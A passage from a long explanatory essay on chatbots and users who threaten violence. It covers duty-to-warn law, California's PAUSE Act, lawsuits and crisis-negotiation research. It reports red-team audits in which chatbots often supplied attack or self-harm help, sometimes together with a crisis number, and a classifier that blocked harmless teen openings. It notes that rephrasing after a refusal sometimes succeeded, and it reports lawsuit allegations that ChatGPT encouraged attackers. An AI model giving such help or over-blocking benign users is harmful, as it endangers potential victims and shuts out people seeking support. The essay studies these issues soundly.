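But Claude and Meta AI revealed about equally little harmful information, by nearly opposite methods. Claude kept replying and refusing. Meta AI has a classifier that blocked the conversation before the model could answer in 87 per cent of runs. So a product can withhold harmful information for 20 messages without ending the chat, if it refuses consistently.

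Most of Meta AI's blocks also came in response to the harmless opening messages rather than the dangerous requests that followed. It blocked 10 of the 12 self-harm runs, which opened with subjects such as coping with school pressure or body image. The researchers think the classifier worked correctly, and it did against a program trying to extract instructions. But a real teenager who opened with the same question would have been shut out before saying anything alarming, probably without being shown a crisis line.

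Half a year earlier, Meta AI was one of the eight chatbots that regularly helped CCDH's pretend attackers. Meta may have tightened its filters between the two tests, or its classifier may react to the kind of openings McGill used, but the tests differ too much to tell.

### California's proposed pause

The most developed proposal for a firm stop is a California bill, AB 1988, known as the PAUSE Act. Gail Pellerin, a member of the state assembly, introduced it in February 2026. Its sponsor was Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services. The bill defined a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged from the context and not from keywords alone. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) sets out two steps:

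1. After the first such statement, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek human support and show contact details for the 988 crisis line. It would also warn them that a second statement within 72 hours would pause the chat.
2. After a second statement within that time, the chatbot would stop conversing at once. The pause would last until a person at the company had read the statements in context, decided what to do and recorded why.

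During the pause, the company would still show the crisis line, but it couldn't call the pause a punishment or tell the user how dangerous they seemed. It would also have to publish its policy on what could happen next, such as lifting the pause, closing the account or notifying the authorities.

The bill applied to "companion chatbots". The official analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), includes general products such as ChatGPT and Gemini in that category when they can sustain a relationship with a user. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill because it found the definition too broad. Staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, recommended supporting the bill, according to the board's *Companion Chatbots* (2026).

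The bill, like crisis negotiation, aims to let time pass. Its findings describe violent intent as often a moment of acute distress and narrowed thinking, and say that time-based pauses can make people less impulsive. Negotiators would keep talking to the person during that time, but the bill treats the conversation as part of what keeps the person brooding. It also declares companion chatbots unsuitable for crisis counselling or risk assessment, which would rule out both approaches that negotiators and assessors might recommend.

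The woman in Lee County lived in Florida, but her messages show how the bill might have worked. Her 5:10 a.m. message would have triggered the warning. After her message at 1:07 the next morning, which mentioned a new gun, Claude would have had to stop replying just when an assessor would have had the most to ask. But a reviewer would have had to read both messages, and the woman would have known since the first morning that this might happen.

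The bill set no deadline for the reviewer, so a company with a small team could leave an angry user without a reply all weekend. An earlier version had a fixed pause of 20 minutes, which Pellerin replaced with human review in April. That was mostly an improvement, since a 20-minute pause achieves little if the user has a loaded gun and nobody is reading the conversation. The first warning is also an ultimatum, and some users would respond by keeping the second threat to themselves.

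The bill passed the Assembly and reached the Senate in May. The Senate committee scheduled three hearings in June, but Pellerin had each one cancelled. The legislative session ended on 31 August, and AB 1988 is not among the notable passed bills that the law firm Wiley lists in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), so the bill has almost certainly died. In September the governor signed other bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

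Nearly a dozen states have recently passed laws that require companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer users to help. None of those laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. So companies still mostly decide for themselves when to end one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices.

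### Refusing information and refusing contact

The case for stopping combines two kinds of refusal. A chatbot can refuse to give information, such as where someone lives or which gun to buy, or it can refuse to keep talking. The reply "I won't help you find out when your brother is home, but what happened with the house?" withholds information but continues the conversation.

Nearly all the evidence from CCDH and McGill is about information that could help someone carry out violence, which many chatbots were far too ready to provide. Even someone committed to negotiation should accept that a chatbot must refuse to provide it, just as police negotiators don't give a barricaded man more ammunition to keep him talking.

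CCDH's results also suggest that continuing the conversation can be useful. My AI's refusals tended to be curt, while Claude's were fuller and included attempts to talk the user out of violence. CCDH gave Claude credit for those attempts, which a chatbot can't make after it has ended the chat. Nobody knows whether Claude's arguments would have persuaded a real 13-year-old, since the boys in the test were fictional.

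Most refusals in the McGill audit did little to put users in touch with a person. Chatbots mentioned a crisis line or similar resource in 58 per cent of the self-harm runs but only 12 per cent of the runs about attacking a venue. When they did offer one to a user planning violence, they typically adapted the wording from suicide hotlines. These shortcomings are partly excusable because the simulated user was asking for instructions rather than comfort, but a man who says he is about to kill his brother has a greater need for someone to call.

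Including a crisis line number doesn't make a dangerous answer safe. In three of the self-harm runs, the chatbot gave the user both the number and the harmful content.

The argument for ending the chat is strongest when a user is fixated on violence, because refusing information doesn't stop the fixation. A user could spend every night for two months describing how he would kill his ex-girlfriend, receive no useful facts, and still rehearse the murder with a patient listener. A chatbot can refuse to take part without ending the chat, by telling him that it won't go over the killing again and asking whether he has slept or is still going to work. Some users will return to the killing every time, and for them OpenAI's rule on fixation makes sense, particularly if somebody reads the chat when it ends.

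Once the chat ends, the chatbot can no longer influence the user, and nobody learns what he would have typed next. He might have mentioned that he had sold the gun, or that he was sitting outside his brother's house. Losing those messages may be acceptable if a reviewer is already reading and can call the police. If nobody is reading, the company has cut off its only source of information about someone it considers dangerous.

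### What the user does next

Ending a chat cuts off a user's access to help only if they don't find it elsewhere. Claude users can start a new chat, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account. When CCDH ran its test, a user Claude refused could have tried eight other popular products that would probably have helped.

Trying again on the same product may also work. The McGill researchers usually repeated each attack three times, and in 27 per cent of their test conditions some repeats succeeded while others failed. The figure was 50 per cent for Gemini, 35 per cent for ChatGPT and about 5 per cent for the small Claude model. (The attacking program worded its messages differently each time, so some of the variation came from the attacker.) A determined user who is refused by an inconsistent product may therefore learn to rephrase.

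The argument about the harm done by mistakes is weaker if people can easily open another chat. Closing a chat then does little harm to someone who was venting, but it also does little to stop someone who is planning an attack. A company could make its bans harder to get around, but a mistaken ban would then do more harm to an innocent user.

Ending the conversation might work better on people who act on impulse. Someone who is furious at five in the morning may not bother to set up a new account, and may go to bed. Or they may feel that even the chatbot has given up on them, and leave to carry out the threat. Negotiators would expect the second reaction more often than the PAUSE Act's supporters would. The tests can't show which reaction is more common, because both used invented users and measured only what the chatbots said.

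OpenAI could partly answer this question by comparing users just above its threshold for ending a chat with similar users just below it. It could check how many return to the same subject within a week, whether their language becomes more or less violent, and how many open a second account. It would still miss users who moved to another company's chatbot, unless the companies shared information.

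## The case for a duty to warn, and the case against

If a man tells a chatbot that he's going to kill his brother tonight, the brother needs that information most. A negotiator would keep the man talking, an assessor would ask about a gun, and a cautious company might close the chat, but the brother could still be unaware of the threat. American courts have dealt with a version of this problem involving therapists since the 1970s.

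### What happened in Tarasoff

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she got home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians told the campus police by phone and letter, and asked them to detain him. Officers found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Poddar stopped going to therapy, and that October he killed her. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents, and her parents sued the university.

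The clinicians reported Poddar to the police, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic do now. The report failed to protect Tarasoff because the police misjudged him and nobody warned her. If she had known, she could have stayed with friends.

In 1974, California's Supreme Court held in the Tarasoff case that the therapists had a duty to warn. In 1976, after a rehearing, it replaced this with a broader duty to protect. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, explains that under the later rule, therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone they can reasonably identify must take reasonable care to protect that person. A warning is one way to do so, and having the patient admitted to hospital may be another. The words "should determine" mean that a therapist who misses an obvious danger still has the duty.

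California put the rule into a statute in 1985 and removed the word "warn" from it in 2013. Warning is still the practical way to comply, because therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit but don't require them to disclose a threat, and four have neither rule.

### Whether a chatbot company is enough like a therapist

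American negligence law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else. Therapists are an exception because they have a special relationship with the patient, can tell who is in danger, and have some professional ability to predict violence. All three reasons apply less strongly to a chatbot company.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argued in a court filing on 29 October 2026 that a special relationship existed. He said that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the attacker (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. This is plainly true, and it may defeat any claim that rests on California's statute. It is a weaker answer to the principle of a duty to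 warn, because the court in 1976 had no such statute and reasoned from ordinary negligence law.

Stacey's argument also has a problem, because people confide in many products, and nobody thinks the maker of a notes app becomes its users' therapist. But a notes app doesn't ask users how they feel, and its maker doesn't usually employ people to read the worrying entries.

A therapist who warns a victim breaks a promise of confidentiality, which was the main objection to the duty. Lior points out that AI companies have promised their users much less confidentiality, which makes a duty easier to justify. The reasoning is sound for now, though it rewards companies for weak privacy. The argument would largely fail if courts or lawmakers later made chats as confidential as therapy.

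Only some chatbot cases involve an identifiable victim. The Florida analyst talked about one particular ex-girlfriend, whom the police could have found in an afternoon. Someone who says that everyone at school will be sorry could be said to have identified several hundred people or nobody. American courts have disagreed about how identifiable the victim must be. If they applied a strict standard to AI companies, the duty would cover stalkers and violent partners but exclude many of the mass shootings that led people to demand it.

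Proving that a company could have foreseen violence is even harder. Lior notes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to show that they can predict it, and a company reviewer has never met the user. But a court could avoid much of this difficulty by asking only what the reviewers concluded. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If a jury accepted that, OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody at the company could have foreseen danger.

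A duty that depends on what staff know also gives companies a reason not to find out. A company with diligent reviewers would face more lawsuits than one that never looked. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, at least now that the risk of serious harm is clear.

The therapist comparison matters less if the chatbot helped with the attack. Poddar's psychologist did nothing to help him kill Tarasoff, so the court had to find a special relationship to hold the therapists responsible for failing to act. A company can be responsible for its own product without one. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a Mother Jones report, based on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT called the attacker's 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later advised on improving it. If that is accurate, the families have a claim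 that doesn't depend on anyone's duty to call the police.

### Why a company should have to tell someone

The simplest argument for a duty to warn is that the company may hold the only evidence. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and injuring seven people. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive called Tannerite he could legally buy, what calibre of gun would set it off, and which phones didn't require personal information. OpenAI found the conversation only after the police had named him.

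A duty to warn covers reporting evidence of a threat but not finding it. Such a duty would have changed nothing in Las Vegas, because no one at OpenAI had read the chat. OpenAI set up a monitoring channel called AutoInvestigator after the explosion, and its monitoring flagged the Tumbler Ridge user the following June.

The police can check the evidence against records and witnesses that no company has. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should therefore decide which threats are credible. He wants AI companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. He also thinks OpenAI is reluctant to volunteer chats that could show its product helping to plan an attack. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

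In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort proposes a different model based on the American rules for child sexual abuse material. Companies that learn of such material must report it to a central tipline, which forwards it to the right police force. A large provider that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000. Under the proposal, companies would send serious threats to a similar tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see.

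The main attraction of a central body is that it could employ threat assessors that a small company can't afford. It might also notice when one person makes the same threat on three different chatbots. But reviewers will disagree about a statement like "I could strangle him", which is legal, whereas an image of child abuse is illegal in itself and usually recognisable on sight.

A tipline would also help identify the right police force. Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911* explains that a chat service often has no reliable address for its user. The user may be on hotel Wi-Fi or a borrowed phone, and an emergency call has to reach the correct local centre. If the threat is for "tonight", an hour's delay in identifying the county could matter more than any legal threshold.

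### What a duty would cost

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, made the case against compulsory reporting in a newspaper column soon after Tumbler Ridge. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that making chatbot companies liable for what users write in private would encourage them to watch users more closely. He also doubts that the rule would stop at chatbots, because technology companies carry emails, text messages and stored documents too. It is hard to explain why a company should have to report a threat to the police when it is typed to Claude but not when the same sentence appears in an online draft.

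The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches restricts the government, but a private company may generally search its own servers. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the Times that a reporting requirement might turn companies into agents of the government and make their present investigations unconstitutional. A defendant could then ask a court to throw out the evidence, so the requirement might make some attackers harder to convict. Zadig still thinks that a company that becomes aware of a threat has an ethical obligation to act.

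The child-protection law avoids part of this problem because it requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. A law on threats could do the same, but it would give companies an incentive to look less, so lawmakers would have to choose between the two problems.

Police visits can also do harm. OpenAI has said it worries about reporting people who turn out to have had no violent intent, because an interrogation can be distressing. Van Dort, who favours compulsory reporting, accepts that officers at the door may startle someone and lead to serious injury. The deputies in Lee County detained the woman without incident, but surprising a frightened person with a new gun is especially dangerous.

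The visits also might not fall evenly across groups. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers for offensive language could be up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as other tweets. Today's systems handle context much better, and offensive language isn't the same as a threat. Still, a reviewer who doesn't know a user's slang may mistake a joke for a plan, and the police may treat two users differently even when the company has treated them alike. A company that refers people to the police should check whether its mistakes fall mostly on particular groups.

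Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, raises the opposite worry, that the police will do nothing. More reports could overwhelm them, and they can't do much with a report that isn't "timely, relevant and actionable". American banks file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, so Marple's model isn't reassuring on this point.

### Whether people stop talking

One objection to a duty to warn is that it could cause violence. A dissenting judge in Tarasoff predicted that if patients knew a therapist might report them, the dangerous ones would say less or stay away, and fewer of them would get the treatment that might have stopped them.

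Griffin Edwards, an economist, tested the prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States adopted their rules for therapists at different times and in different forms, so he could compare how homicide rates changed in states with and without a mandatory duty. He controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. He estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by 5 per cent.

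That would be a disastrous result for a law intended to save lives, but there are reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The United States had more than 20,000 homicides a year in the early 1990s, so 5 per cent nationwide would have meant over 1,000 extra deaths annually. It is hard to believe that therapy would have prevented that many killings if the killers had felt free to talk. Homicide also rose and fell sharply in those decades, at different times in different places, so if a state adopted a duty just before a local rise, the law would appear to have caused it. Economists have also since found that such comparisons can mislead when states change their laws at different times and the effects develop gradually.

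Edwards also couldn't tell whether patients kept quiet or therapists avoided dangerous patients for fear of a lawsuit. A rough parallel to the second possibility would be a company that bans anyone who mentions violence. The study is a reason to take seriously the risk of silencing people, but it doesn't justify applying the 5 per cent figure to chatbots.

An experiment with teenagers gives more direct evidence that promises of confidentiality affect what people are willing to disclose. Ford and colleagues (1997) had 562 Californian high-school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Among students who heard either promise, 46.5 per cent were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39 per cent of those who heard none. Of the students promised complete confidentiality,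 72 per cent would return to the doctor, compared with 62 per cent of those who heard about exceptions.

The students were predicting their own behavior and might act differently in practice, and the doctor wasn't asking about plans to kill anyone. But the effects are moderate and believable, and they suggest that an honest statement of the limits would lose some people but keep most.

An AI company could run much the same experiment by showing some users a clear notice about human review and comparing what they discuss with what other users discuss. It would need to measure more than the number of threats, because a drop could mean that angry people had lost an outlet, that people had stopped making threats as jokes, or that people planning attacks had moved to an unmonitored chatbot.

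Only the last of these obviously harms potential victims. The first harms the users, and perhaps other people too, if talking would have calmed the users down. A company could avoid silencing anyone by not mentioning its referrals, but users would then confide under a false impression, which news coverage of arrests would soon correct anyway.

### Geist's alternative and the NYU framework

Geist wants companies to disclose their full policies on user safety, including their standard for going further than a ban, and to publish yearly totals of their reports to the police. If the standards proved too strict, the government could work out uniform ones. He accepts that in hindsight a report would have been better than a ban in the Tumbler Ridge case, but he thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

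This is a sensible minimum, and companies could do most of it without a new law. But publishing a bad threshold doesn't improve it. If OpenAI had told everyone in June 2025 that it reported only credible and imminent planning, its reviewers would still have had a reason not to call. Geist would presumably answer that Canadians could have objected before the shooting instead of after it. Perhaps a few would have, though most people don't read a company's reporting policy until something has gone wrong.

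A report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy goes somewhat further. As Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises it, the report separates what a company does with its own user from what it tells the government:

- When a threat of serious violence is credible, specific and imminent, a person reviews it and the company refers it to the authorities.
- When content is concerning but not clearly illegal, the company decides what to do.
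- When a case is linked to a personal crisis, the 988 crisis line is a possible source of support.

Companies would have to maintain, publish and follow a policy on violence. They would have no general duty to monitor users, and the legal test would be whether they had carried out the policy in good faith.

The separation is useful because much of the public argument treats a ban and a police report as the only choices. A company could pause a user's access to information about weapons, have a person look at the chat and suggest a crisis line without creating a police file. The middle category would probably contain most of the difficult cases, including the conditional threat about Friday.

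However, "credible, specific and imminent" is a stricter test than OpenAI now applies, since OpenAI no longer requires a target, a means or a time. On OpenAI's account of June 2025, the Tumbler Ridge conversations wouldn't have met that stricter test. The duty to follow a published policy might have mattered more. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's public relations side overruled the safety team's recommendation to call the police. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls that false. Under the NYU framework, a policy could state who decides whether to call the police, and a regulator could check whether that person did.

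### What the law requires in December 2026

The United States doesn't require AI companies to report threats of violence. The main federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, generally prohibits communication providers from disclosing what their customers write. Its emergency exception, which Van Dort quotes, lets a provider tell the authorities if it believes "in good faith" that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers only disclosure to the government, so a company that wanted to show a woman her ex-boyfriend's messages about her would need another legal basis.

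It is now unclear whether that statute covers chatbots. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs secret, and her finding isn't a general ruling that the Act doesn't apply. But if other judges hold that it doesn't, users will lose a possible protection that many didn't know about, and AI companies won't need an emergency under the Act to report them.

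The state chatbot laws that Hanson describes deal with suicide and self-harm, and even California's PAUSE Act would have let the company decide whether to notify the authorities.

The European Union does have a reporting duty. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, hosting providers must promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty extends to crimes that are only likely to happen. Article 18 covers hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms. "Suspicion" is a much lower threshold than the "imminent and credible" risk in OpenAI's policy.

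Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they count as hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. A saved chat history looks much like this kind of storage, although the chatbot's replies don't fit the definition because the user didn't provide them. The company can therefore argue that it runs a different kind of service that happens to keep records, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument after an attack.

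Canada's privacy law, like the American statute, permits emergency disclosure but doesn't require it. Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, could change that. According to DLA Piper (2026), the bill's main measure is a temporary ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The bill would also set up a Digital Safety Commission with strong powers to investigate. Chatbot companies would have to have procedures for intervening in a crisis, which Global News reports would cover violence as well as self-harm and suicide.

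Bill C-34 doesn't specify when a company must call the police. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* criticises the bill for leaving this to later regulations. The Epoch Times column *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties combined with fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will push companies to monitor and report more chats. Companies do tend to over-report when they can be fined only for failing to report. The regulations could reduce that pressure by setting a clear threshold and by penalising careless reports too.

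### The lawsuits

American judges may establish a duty to warn before any legislature does. By the start of September 2026, Bond had counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Several raise the question of what a company must do about a dangerous user.

| Case | Main allegation | Last reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tumbler Ridge (41 suits against OpenAI) | OpenAI should have told the police about the account it banned | OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them on 18 November 2026 |
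| Jane Doe, a stalking victim, against OpenAI | OpenAI knew the man was dangerous but warned nobody named in his chats | Suit filed by April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting, against OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss it |
| Murder of a mother by her son, against OpenAI | ChatGPT played a role in the killing and the son's suicide | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it in April 2026 |
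| Gavalas, against Google | Gemini encouraged a man to kill himself, and Google left his account open after 38 flags in five weeks | Suit filed on 4 March 2026 |

Doe's case is the closest to Tarasoff because it involves identifiable people in danger and a company that had allegedly noticed something wrong. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that, according to Doe, OpenAI had flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity before it deactivated his account. In her complaint, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Doe also argues that OpenAI designed the product badly, making it likely to reinforce a user's delusions and fixation on particular people. A court could rule for her on that ground without deciding whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

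In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge let the case of the murdered mother continue because parallel state proceedings wouldn't resolve every claim. That decision therefore doesn't help either side on the duty to warn.

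The Tumbler Ridge suits are the most likely to produce a ruling on a duty to warn. Seven families sued in April, 30 people who were at the school followed on 2 September, and the province of British Columbia sued later that month. OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. The plaintiffs also have a financial reason to keep their cases there, because British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with very little.

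In November OpenAI also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. That argument is relevant to what ChatGPT told the attacker, but much less so to the claim that OpenAI's employees should have warned someone. If a publisher's staff learned of a planned shooting, the freedom to publish novels wouldn't excuse their silence. By early December there was no reported ruling on whether the suits can go ahead.

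Judge Corley did rule on the chat logs, which OpenAI wanted to keep sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. Corley described ChatGPT's responses as a central issue in the Tumbler Ridge cases, so the public should be able to read both the users' messages and ChatGPT's replies, unlike the police who dealt with the Florida analyst and the Brazilian farmer.

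## Does crisis negotiation work, and which parts of it matter?

All four answers depend partly on how much talking helps. If patient talk reliably prevents violence, closing a chat with an angry user is a serious mistake, and a company that calls the police should keep its model talking until they arrive. If it doesn't, refusing and leaving the matter to someone else does little harm.

Negotiators are confident that crisis negotiation works, and they often cite a figure of 95 per cent. Miller, in *Hostage Negotiation*, gives this as the success rate of containing a person and negotiating. Poorboy and Quinby repeat it as the share of critical incidents that negotiation resolves without injury or death, and contrast it with police assaults in hostage situations, 78 per cent of which cause injuries or deaths.

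The two figures aren't a fair comparison. Police usually storm a building when talking has failed or when someone inside has started shooting, so the assaults involve the worst cases.

### What the police records show

The largest collection of cases is the FBI's Hostage and Barricade Database System, to which other police forces report voluntarily. In a 2004 analysis of it, Lipetsker found that 58.5 per cent of incidents ended by negotiation or surrender and 6.4 per cent in the person's suicide. The 58.5 per cent is much lower than the 95 per cent mainly because it measures how incidents ended, while the 95 per cent measures whether anyone got hurt.

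Neller and Healy (2021), in *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, used 7,216 of the FBI's cases from a 35-year period to build two scoring tools for commanders. One estimates whether an incident will end by negotiation or surrender, and the other estimates whether the person will become violent after the incident begins. They looked for predictors in two subsamples, combined and weighted them in a third, and tested the tools on three more because some patterns in any large data set are due to chance. Both tools predicted acceptably well in every subsample.

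The circumstances of an incident can therefore help a commander predict how it will end. This also means that some apparent negotiating successes were likely before the negotiator said much.

In *Predictors of Successful Resolutions and Avoidance of Harms in Crisis Negotiations*, Steve Pace and three colleagues at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, analysed records from 1982 to 2023 in the same database. Facts about the incident generally predicted the outcome better than facts about the person. The table lists their main findings, with another possible explanation for each.

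| Factor | What it went with | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trained responder made the first contact | More negotiated endings | Calm incidents leave time for a trained person to arrive |
| Police spoke through a device, presumably a phone in most cases | More negotiated endings | Someone who picks up the phone is already willing to talk |
| Police used a loudspeaker | Fewer negotiated endings, more tactical ones | Police use loudspeakers when the person won't pick up |
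| Weapons or damage to property at the scene | Fewer negotiated endings | The person was more dangerous from the start |
| The commander regularly trained with the SWAT (tactical) team | More violence after the incident began | Such commanders may get the more dangerous incidents |

The finding about first contact matters here because a chatbot is always the first to reply. The researchers may be right to conclude that training is the foundation of negotiation, but the figures would look much the same if training made little difference and trained people got the easier cases.

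A smaller but more detailed set of records from England covers 166 negotiator deployments by Norfolk and Suffolk police in 2015 and 2016. Of the 151 with a known outcome, 149 (99 per cent) ended without injury to the person in crisis. But only 85 of the 166 ended through negotiation. In 46 the person surrendered without negotiating, and in 18 armed officers or another police unit intervened.

The excellent English figures come mainly from people who weren't threatening to kill somebody else. In 73 of the English deployments the person was suicidal or threatening self-harm, and only 11 involved a hostage or other victim. Alexander (2011), in *Hostage and Crisis Incidents*, found a similar pattern in Scotland, with a risk of self-harm in 59 per cent of 315 deployments and a hostage in 6 per cent.

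### Why peaceful endings don't prove that talking caused them

The main difficulty is that the FBI's database contains only incidents in which somebody negotiated, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without negotiation. Police forces choose which incidents to report, and may be more willing to report a rescue than a failure. Neller and Healy also expect many omissions and coding errors.

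Police also contained the person in most of these incidents. A man who comes out after four hours has spent that time listening to a sympathetic negotiator and seeing armed officers outside his window. Either could have persuaded him, and researchers couldn't tell which by studying more cases like his.

Some people are also looking for a way out before the negotiator starts. Chula Rupasinha, a former London negotiator, describes such a case in The Psychologist's *How do you get someone in crisis to choose life?* (2023). An armed man at a domestic siege had refused everything the local officers suggested, though they were doing a good job. When Rupasinha walked up in a suit, the man guessed he was the negotiator and soon came out. Rupasinha thinks the man needed an excuse to change his mind and could give in to someone who didn't look like the police he had already refused. A database would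 record this as a successful negotiation, though Rupasinha says he had done nothing.

Researchers could make better comparisons. Scottish police recorded about 1,600 incidents between 2005 and 2008 but used negotiators in only 315 of them. Researchers could compare those 315 with similar incidents in which negotiators were on call but never took part. They could also compare American cities that set up negotiating teams in different years, much as Edwards did with states' duty-to-warn laws. Neither comparison would be as good as a randomized experiment, but nobody is going to withhold negotiators from sieges at random.

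Even without a controlled trial, it's still reasonable to believe that police saved lives when they stopped giving gunmen ultimatums and storming in, because assaults kill people in obvious ways. But a chatbot company is choosing between talking and ending the chat, and the police records contain almost nothing about people whom everybody left alone.

### Matching the other person's way of speaking

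Researchers who study the conversations themselves avoid some of these problems, because they can see how a person responds to particular words. But they need recordings or transcripts, so their samples are small.

In *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, Taylor and Thomas analyzed transcripts of nine hostage crises from American police departments, containing 10,486 utterances. Four of the negotiations ended peacefully and five didn't. A computer program counted how often each speaker used 18 kinds of language, such as articles, the present tense and words for positive emotion. Two speakers match in style if, for example, both talk mostly about the present.

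The average correlation between the negotiator's and the hostage taker's language was 0.46 in successful cases and 0.05 in unsuccessful cases (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Matching was also steadier in the successful cases, while in all five unsuccessful cases it swung between high and low.

Who led the conversation also seems to have mattered. In successful negotiations, hostage takers tended to follow the negotiator in talking about the present, positive feelings and possible causes of the problem. In failed ones, the hostage taker more often set the tone, saying "no" and "I" a lot and talking about what divided the two sides. This suggests that a negotiator shouldn't just copy an angry hostage taker's style, because that may draw the negotiator into arguing too.

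But there are good reasons not to rely on the study:

- Nine conversations are very few, and the main statistical test compared 36 scores for kinds of language, not nine negotiations. It can't tell us how far the result would hold in a tenth.
- Taylor and Thomas had predicted that matching would rise towards the end of successful cases and fall towards the end of failures. It didn't do so consistently, and they noticed the difference in steadiness afterwards.
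- When they compared each utterance with the reply to it, successful and unsuccessful cases matched about equally overall (0.05 and 0.04).
- A man who has decided to give up may start to talk like the negotiator. In that case, the matching is a result of the success and didn't help to bring it about.

Rogan (2011) then found nearly the opposite. According to Grubb, who reviews both studies, matching was higher overall in incidents that ended in suicide than in those that ended in surrender. Rogan suggests that negotiators may try harder to connect with someone they fear is about to die. Matching rose through the first half of the surrenders and then fell, while in the suicides it fell at first and then fluctuated.

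Grubb correctly points out that unstable language matching was associated with bad endings in both studies. But matching wasn't steady in Rogan's surrenders either, since it rose and then fell. Outside police work, studies have linked matched language sometimes to more cooperation and sometimes to less. I would be surprised if matching were irrelevant, but these studies don't justify teaching it to a negotiator or training it into a model.

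### Challenging what the person says

*Overcoming suicidal persons' resistance using productive communicative challenges during police crisis negotiations* (Sikveland, Kevoe-Feldman and Stokoe, 2018) found that good negotiators challenge people in crisis, and that this can work, even though police training warns against it. The study used field recordings of British negotiators and American emergency calls, all with suicidal people. It applied conversation analysis, which involves transcribing talk in fine detail, including the pauses, and examining how each turn affects the next.

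In one emergency call, a suicidal man mentioned that his girlfriend was pregnant. The call taker asked, "Isn't that a reason to not jump?" In a discussion published by The Psychologist, Kevoe-Feldman gave this as an example of a challenge that helped. The question used something the man had brought up himself, so he couldn't easily dismiss it as a stranger's opinion.

Challenges failed when they were less grounded in what the person had said, because the person could refute them. For example, if a negotiator told a man to think of his family, when he had never mentioned one, he might answer that they'd be better off without him. Criticising the person is also risky. In one case, a negotiator failed to get a man to surrender his gun partly because the negotiator criticised the man himself more than his actions.

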